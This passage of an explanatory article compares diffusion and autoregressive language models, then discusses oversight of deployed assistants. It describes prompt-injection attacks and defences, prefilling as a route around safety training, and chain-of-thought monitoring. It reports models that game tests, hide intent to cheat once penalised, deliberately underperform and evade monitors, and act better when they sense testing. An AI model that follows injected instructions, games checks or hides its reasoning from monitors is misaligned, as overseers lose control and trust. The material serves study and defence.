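| MATH, after post-training | 42.2 | 56.7 | 75.5 |

iLLaDA shows that a model can reach this level without next-token prediction or a causal mask. It cannot show which method is better, because the training data differed and only Qwen2.5 had reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues think that explains much of the gap after post-training, and they note that they did not train a matched autoregressive model.

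In matched experiments, diffusion models have consistently needed more computation to train than autoregressive models. A 2023 study cited by Dieleman found one early diffusion model to be 64 times less efficient, and a later study found masked diffusion to be 16 times less efficient. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* repeated the measurement with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. The table shows how much more computation diffusion needed to predict text as well as an autoregressive model.

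| Diffusion model | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored on random orders | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they would use | 12.8 times |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

Part of the original gap came from the scoring. The usual estimate averages over filling in tokens in random orders, but in practice the software fills in the most certain tokens first. The rest of the table shows that training takes less compute as the blocks shrink. With blocks of one token, the model would write strictly left to right.

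A likely reason is that a fixed order gives a model less to learn. For a four-word text, a next-token model has to learn four kinds of prediction, one for each word given the words before it. A masked diffusion model has to learn to predict each word from any subset of the other three, which makes 4 × 2³ = 32 kinds.

Autoregressive models may also work in orders other than left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Playground* (2026) trained small models on points in a plane, written as strings of bits. Reversing the order of the bits barely affected the autoregressive model, which still outperformed masked diffusion. But these are toy data, and real text is slightly easier to predict forwards than backwards.

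The extra variety may help when text is scarce. An autoregressive model trains on the same predictions each time a text is repeated, while a diffusion model trains on the text with different gaps. Nie and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one led by Mihir Prabhudesai and the other by Jinjie Ni, to support the claim that diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones when both must reuse limited data. In Ni's experiments, diffusion models could keep improving over 96 passes through a billion tokens. iLLaDA also generally kept improving over 12 passes through its 25 billion tokens of instruction data, though this test included no autoregressive model for comparison.

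### Reversal tests

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) write in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that LLaDA's developers also reported an advantage on reversed questions. Other researchers have since found that masked diffusion models are much less affected by the reversal curse than comparable autoregressive models.

The usual explanation is that masked training sometimes hides the name in "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", so the model has to predict it from the title. Jeon and colleagues consider this incomplete, because learning to fill a blank before the title doesn't obviously teach a model to fill one after it, as in "the director of A Journey Through Time is (blank)".

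They analyse a model with a single layer, where a visible token B adds this amount to the score for predicting A at a blank:

attention from the blank to B × strength of the link from B to A

The most common ways of marking positions affect queries and keys but not values, so the strength of the link is the same wherever B appears. Training on the first blank strengthens the link, and the model can use it to fill the second blank if it also attends to B there. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated. Experiments on LLaDA and on Dream, a diffusion model made from Qwen2.5, showed patterns consistent with the theory.

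This supports the conclusion from Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments that the reversal curse depends mainly on what the loss trains a model to predict. So switching to diffusion at the end of training may not remove it. DiffusionGemma learned most of its facts through next-token prediction, so it could have inherited the curse from Gemma 4.

### Mercury 2 and Uno

Mercury 2, a closed model that Inception released in February 2026, shows that a diffusion model can come close to a good autoregressive model. In DeepMind's tests, it scored 91.7 on AIME 2026, above Gemma 4, but its average of 86.4 on the seven shared tests was 2.9 points below Gemma 4's. It generated about 600 tokens per second. Inception does not disclose the model's size, so these results are weak evidence of how efficient its design is.

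*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Uno, which uses diffusion only for speed. Uno starts with an ordinary autoregressive model and freezes its weights. It then adds a small set of diffusion weights to every layer and trains them to draft a block of tokens in one pass. In a second pass, the original weights check the draft with the acceptance rule from speculative decoding, so clashing tokens in the draft affect only speed.

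With 8 billion parameters, Uno is about 2.2 times as fast as its autoregressive base for one user and 1.5 times as fast for 64. Sahoo and colleagues summarise this as more than twice as fast at all batch sizes, which is inconsistent with their own figure for 64 users. DiffusionGemma is faster than Uno for a single user, but Uno produces more total text when serving many users at once.

Uno also scored 68.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, against 18.7 percent for DiffusionGemma. That gap is mostly due to Uno's underlying autoregressive model, which a different developer trained separately. A version of the open K2-Horizon models uses the same design, and its autoregressive weights alone determine the output probabilities, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). The Uno version would therefore answer "−1" before working out a sum just as often as its base model would.

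## What deployed systems show about oversight and control

Most commercial assistants write from left to right, and the companies that run them have built their controls around this. They can stop a reply halfway, check a model's reasoning before it acts, and restart an agent from any earlier step. The same design also leaves the model with no built-in way to tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's.

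### Instructions and data in one sequence

When a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens. If an email contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward some files, the model processes that sentence with the same weights it uses for the user's request. An attempt to control a model through such text is called prompt injection.

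Database developers largely solved a similar problem by letting programs send commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Chat software can prevent outsiders from inserting the special tokens that mark each turn, but the model processes those tokens in the same context as all other text. Whether it follows the user rather than instructions in an email depends on its training.

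TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes two forms of prompt injection. In a direct injection, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in a web page, file or other material that a tool supplies. Indirect injections are the greater concern for agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent and the user may never see the text.

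Encoder-decoder models can have this weakness too. T5, for example, received its task and its input text as one sequence. A developer could reserve an encoder for untrusted documents, but the decoder would still draw on the encoder's output and would still have to learn not to follow instructions contained in those documents.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

The main defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and gives tool results no authority of their own. Some training examples contain conflicting instructions. For example, a developer might tell a tutoring assistant not to reveal answers, and a student might then claim that the rule has changed. The model earns a reward for keeping to the developer's rule. It also needs examples where following the lower-ranked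 request is fine, because otherwise it can score well by refusing everything.

OpenAI automated the search for hard training examples for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic, the company rewarded an attacking model, GPT-Red, for finding prompts that made other models violate higher-ranking instructions, then used those prompts in training. One of the attack techniques is called Fake Chain-of-Thought. A model is vulnerable to imitations of its own reasoning because a token's ID does not record who wrote it.

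### Marking instructions and data inside the network

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, tried to build the distinction into the network by adding a vector to each token that shows whether the token belongs to the system's instructions, the user's message or outside data. The label is then present at every position, instead of only at the start of a message. BERT used a similar vector to tell two sentences apart.

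Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the vectors instead. Their method, ASIDE, takes the entries of each data token's vector in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The two pairs are at right angles because multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The word "delete" therefore enters the network as a very different vector in a document than in an instruction. After ordinary instruction tuning, models with this change separated instructions from data better and resisted more injections, even without training on attacks.

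Both teams worked with fairly small open models, and no leading provider has said it uses either method. In addition, a label shows only where text came from, but users sometimes want a model to follow instructions in a document. Someone who asks an agent to "set up the program as the manual describes" is giving the manual some authority, and the model has to judge how much.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

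Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table's results for three Claude models come from Anthropic's post on its browser extension and two VentureBeat articles. The tests differ, so the rows do not show a trend.

| Model | Setting | Attempts by the attacker | Success, model alone | Success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Up to 100 per environment, rate per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
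| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from the model's system card, show how much persistence helps an attacker and that attempts are not independent. If every attempt had a 17.8 percent chance of success, the attacker would have a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once after eight attempts, but reaching that level took 200. Some of the test situations must have been easy to exploit, while in others almost every attempt failed. A customer cannot tell from an average rate per attempt which kind they have.

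Attack success rates have since fallen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 percent before. About one attack in 480 now gets through, compared with one in 27. Astra also resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and also used GPT-Red for these tests, so the figures may overstate Astra's resistance to other kinds of attacker.

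Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With a sample of that size, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

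These are large improvements, but an agent may process thousands of web pages, and an attacker can put the same text in front of many agents. When about 1 percent of attacks on its own browser agent succeeded, Anthropic called this a "meaningful risk" and wrote that no browser agent was immune.

Operators therefore add defences outside the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting, a technique that sets untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt. Other operators limit what an agent may do. If the software blocks an agent from sending anything once it has opened an outside email, an injection in that email cannot make the agent send out data, even if the model follows the injected instructions. But the agent then can't answer the email without asking its user.

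### Replaying, editing and resampling a run

The next token depends only on the weights and the context, so a complete transcript preserves almost all of an agent's state. An operator can reload the transcript up to any point, edit it, and let the model continue.

If an agent deletes the wrong file at step 40, an engineer can restore the context as it stood after step 39 and run step 40 a hundred times. If the agent deletes the file in 30 of those runs, the mistake is a common outcome of that context. The engineer can then remove a misleading log message from the context and run the step another hundred times. If the count drops to 2, the message probably triggered the mistake. The provider can reuse the cache for the text the runs share, so the extra runs take little compute.

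Operators can also resample an agent's actions while it is working. Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ctrl-Z* on an agent they had set up to sneak malicious code into system administration tasks. When an action looked suspicious, the software generated more versions of the same step and compared them before running anything. The new versions tend to be harmless if the agent attacks only occasionally, and frequent attacks make its intent easier to detect. The most effective form of the method, which also reviewed earlier steps, cut successful attacks from 58 to 7 percent and reduced an honest agent's performance by 5 percent.

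Stored tasks also let a developer test a new model before release. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. The new model, Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method has limits. Restoring the text does not restore a deleted file or recall a sent email, and a simulated tool may respond differently from the real one. A transcript without the model's private reasoning is incomplete, as the hangman experiments showed. Rare behaviour takes many runs to find, since a hundred runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 percent. A model may also notice that a situation is artificial and behave better than usual, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its alignment tests.

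### Starting a reply for the model

Customers can also edit the reply itself through prefilling, in which they write the first words of the assistant's turn and the model continues from there.

Developers mostly used prefilling for convenience. A reply that begins with an opening brace is likely to continue as JSON, without an introduction that the customer's software would have to remove. Prefilling can also resume a reply that hit a length limit or help maintain a fictional character's voice. Researchers use it to restart a chain of thought from a chosen sentence and see where it leads. But safety training has proved weaker when someone other than the model has begun the reply.

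Anthropic withdrew prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a request to that model now returns an error if it ends in a half-written assistant message. OpenAI's chat interface has not offered the feature in this form, though DeepSeek has offered it as a beta option. Nobody can withdraw prefilling from open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls all of the text it receives.

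Anthropic points customers to structured outputs instead, which depend on the same step-by-step generation. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero. If a field must contain a number, the model can choose only digits and a few other symbols. This guarantees the format without letting the customer choose the model's opening words, but the number itself can still be wrong.

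### Checking a reply while it is being written

An autoregressive model never changes a token it has already written, so a second model can check a reply as it grows. The checker can keep its own cache and process only the newest token each time. With a diffusion model, a check is final only once the current block is finished.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an output classifier that estimates at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so that the software can stop the reply at once. Together with a classifier for the prompt, it reduced the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. The two classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

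Harmless replies are so common that wrongly blocking even a small share of them affects many people. Suppose 100 replies in a million are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95 of them but also blocks one harmless reply in a thousand. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless replies, so fewer than one in eleven of the replies it blocks are harmful.

Setting a classifier's threshold to catch more misuse also makes it block more harmless uses. Anthropic chose to be cautious with Claude Fable 5.1, whose classifiers guard against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model acknowledges that they still block some harmless uses. They trigger by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

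Classifiers also struggle when a person asks for separate pieces of a dangerous project in different conversations, because each reply may look innocent. If the software shows text to the user immediately, it can stop a reply only after the user has seen the beginning.

Agents are easier to control in this respect, because a command has no effect until the model has finished writing it and the software carries it out, which leaves time for a check. OpenAI monitors for signs of misalignment in all use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Its internal version of the system alerts staff, who can halt the work.

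### Monitoring written reasoning

Checking a model's actions catches a harmful command when it appears, while checking its chain of thought may catch the intention earlier or reveal that a normal-looking command has a bad purpose.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case for monitoring models' written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the position paper that Pachocki co-wrote. Their case rests partly on the fact that only so many sequential steps fit into one forward pass, so models have to write out their reasoning on some tasks. They add that models tend to reason aloud in ordinary language even when they don't have to. This tendency covers many more tasks than the necessity does, but further training can undo it more easily. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity for monitoring fragile and ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider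 them when deciding how to train a model.

An experiment at OpenAI from the same year shows both the benefit and the fragility of monitoring a model's reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60 percent of the instances of two common cheats, and one also given the reasoning caught 95 percent. The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped stating its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

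OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. They found no sign that it hides reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument from serial steps.

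OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. But the two findings are harder to combine than they look. What matters to an operator is roughly

undetected misbehaviour = rate of misbehaviour × share that the monitor misses

If a new model misbehaves half as often but the share of misbehaviour the monitor misses rises from 10 to 30 percent, undetected misbehaviour increases by half. The halved count of flags in the Codex simulation has a similar weakness, because a monitor that relies partly on the chain of thought will raise fewer flags if the model behaves better or if it writes less about what it is doing.

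OpenAI had to address this problem when it revised the card six days after publication. In one section, OpenAI measures how often Astra's reasoning mentions that someone may be grading or monitoring the model. In the revision, it clarified that the figure covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought, so a low count does not rule out that the model was taking its graders into account. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model's alignment that don't depend on its written reasoning.

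Some of this could carry over to other designs. In DeepMind's tests, DiffusionGemma's reasoning was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's. Monitoring requires text that people can understand and that the model depends on, and left-to-right generation is one way to get it.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A developer can calculate an autoregressive model's perplexity exactly, whereas assessing its chains of thought and actions takes judgment. For a typical masked diffusion model, the developer can calculate only a bound on perplexity, so the measure would be less precise if the industry switched to that design.

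In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexities of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and linked them to abilities that appeared over the same period. The table's values come from 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, and the last two columns are derived from those values.

| Point on the curve | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
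| GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4, useful chains of thought | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Solutions to long-standing open problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Abilities that nobody yet knows how to test | 0.68–0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

The steps look small because they are averages per token. Over 100 tokens of code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 adds up to 15, so the newer model gives a typical stretch of that length a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as high as GPT-4 did.

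Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI use an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One such milestone could be a better way of monitoring chains of thought.

A limit of this kind must take effect before models become dangerous, and the curve gives little help in deciding where to set it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. If it were 0.60 for this code, the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the loss that a model could still eliminate, while an equal drop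 from 0.99 would have removed 15 percent.

### Reading the 2026 acceleration

Cotra and Denain date the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's curve to February 2026. They left the company's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the result does not depend on it.

Scores were flat before the break. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, which suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary reason for the fall that followed. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the spring 2026 model as two years of research arriving together. On this account, part of the acceleration is delayed progress, and the steep rate may not last.

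Measurement could also play a part. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the curve may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one. A model that predicts the whole file equally well then goes from 0.91 per token to

0.91 × 1,000 / 900 = 1.01

and appears to have become worse. An uncorrected change like this could have hidden some progress before 2026, though it would not explain a fall among later models with the same tokenizer. OpenAI also concedes that its set of test code is small.

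Indexes of practical ability do not show the same break. In December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

### Objections to a limit on perplexity

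Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 with the company's own loss curve and a set of objections. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. The central objection uses OpenAI's figures, together with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
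|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, since it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a low loss guarantees only a minimum level of ability, so a limit on loss can't set the maximum that a safety limit needs.

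A limit could also change what developers do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, draws two such problems from Anthropic's reply. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to improve their training methods. Heavier use of reinforcement learning would also matter for monitoring, because it can make written reasoning less informative.

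Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but smaller changes would be harder to spot. If a model moved a tenth of its probability at every step to nonsense tokens, its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A loss of 0.76 would become 0.865, and software could remove the nonsense tokens before drawing each word so that they never appeared in the output.

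Even when perplexity is reported honestly, a less accurate model can score better because it is more confident, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two tokens. The first gets all ten right, giving the right token a probability of 60 percent each time, and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. The second gives the right token 99 percent nine times and 10 percent once, and has a better log-perplexity of 0.24 despite its mistake. This matters less for averages over large bodies of text than for small test sets.

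Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit, provided a competent third party enforces it. They think that a shared test set would be easy to create and that auditors would catch the worst manipulation. They worry most about the unused improvements that would build up under the limit, because a company that broke the agreement or stole the methods could catch up very quickly. They would also restrict research on pretraining methods.

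Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to verify the results, because only people inside a company can test its unreleased models. The second measure tests for the weakness that OpenAI found in Astra, which pretraining loss could not have revealed.
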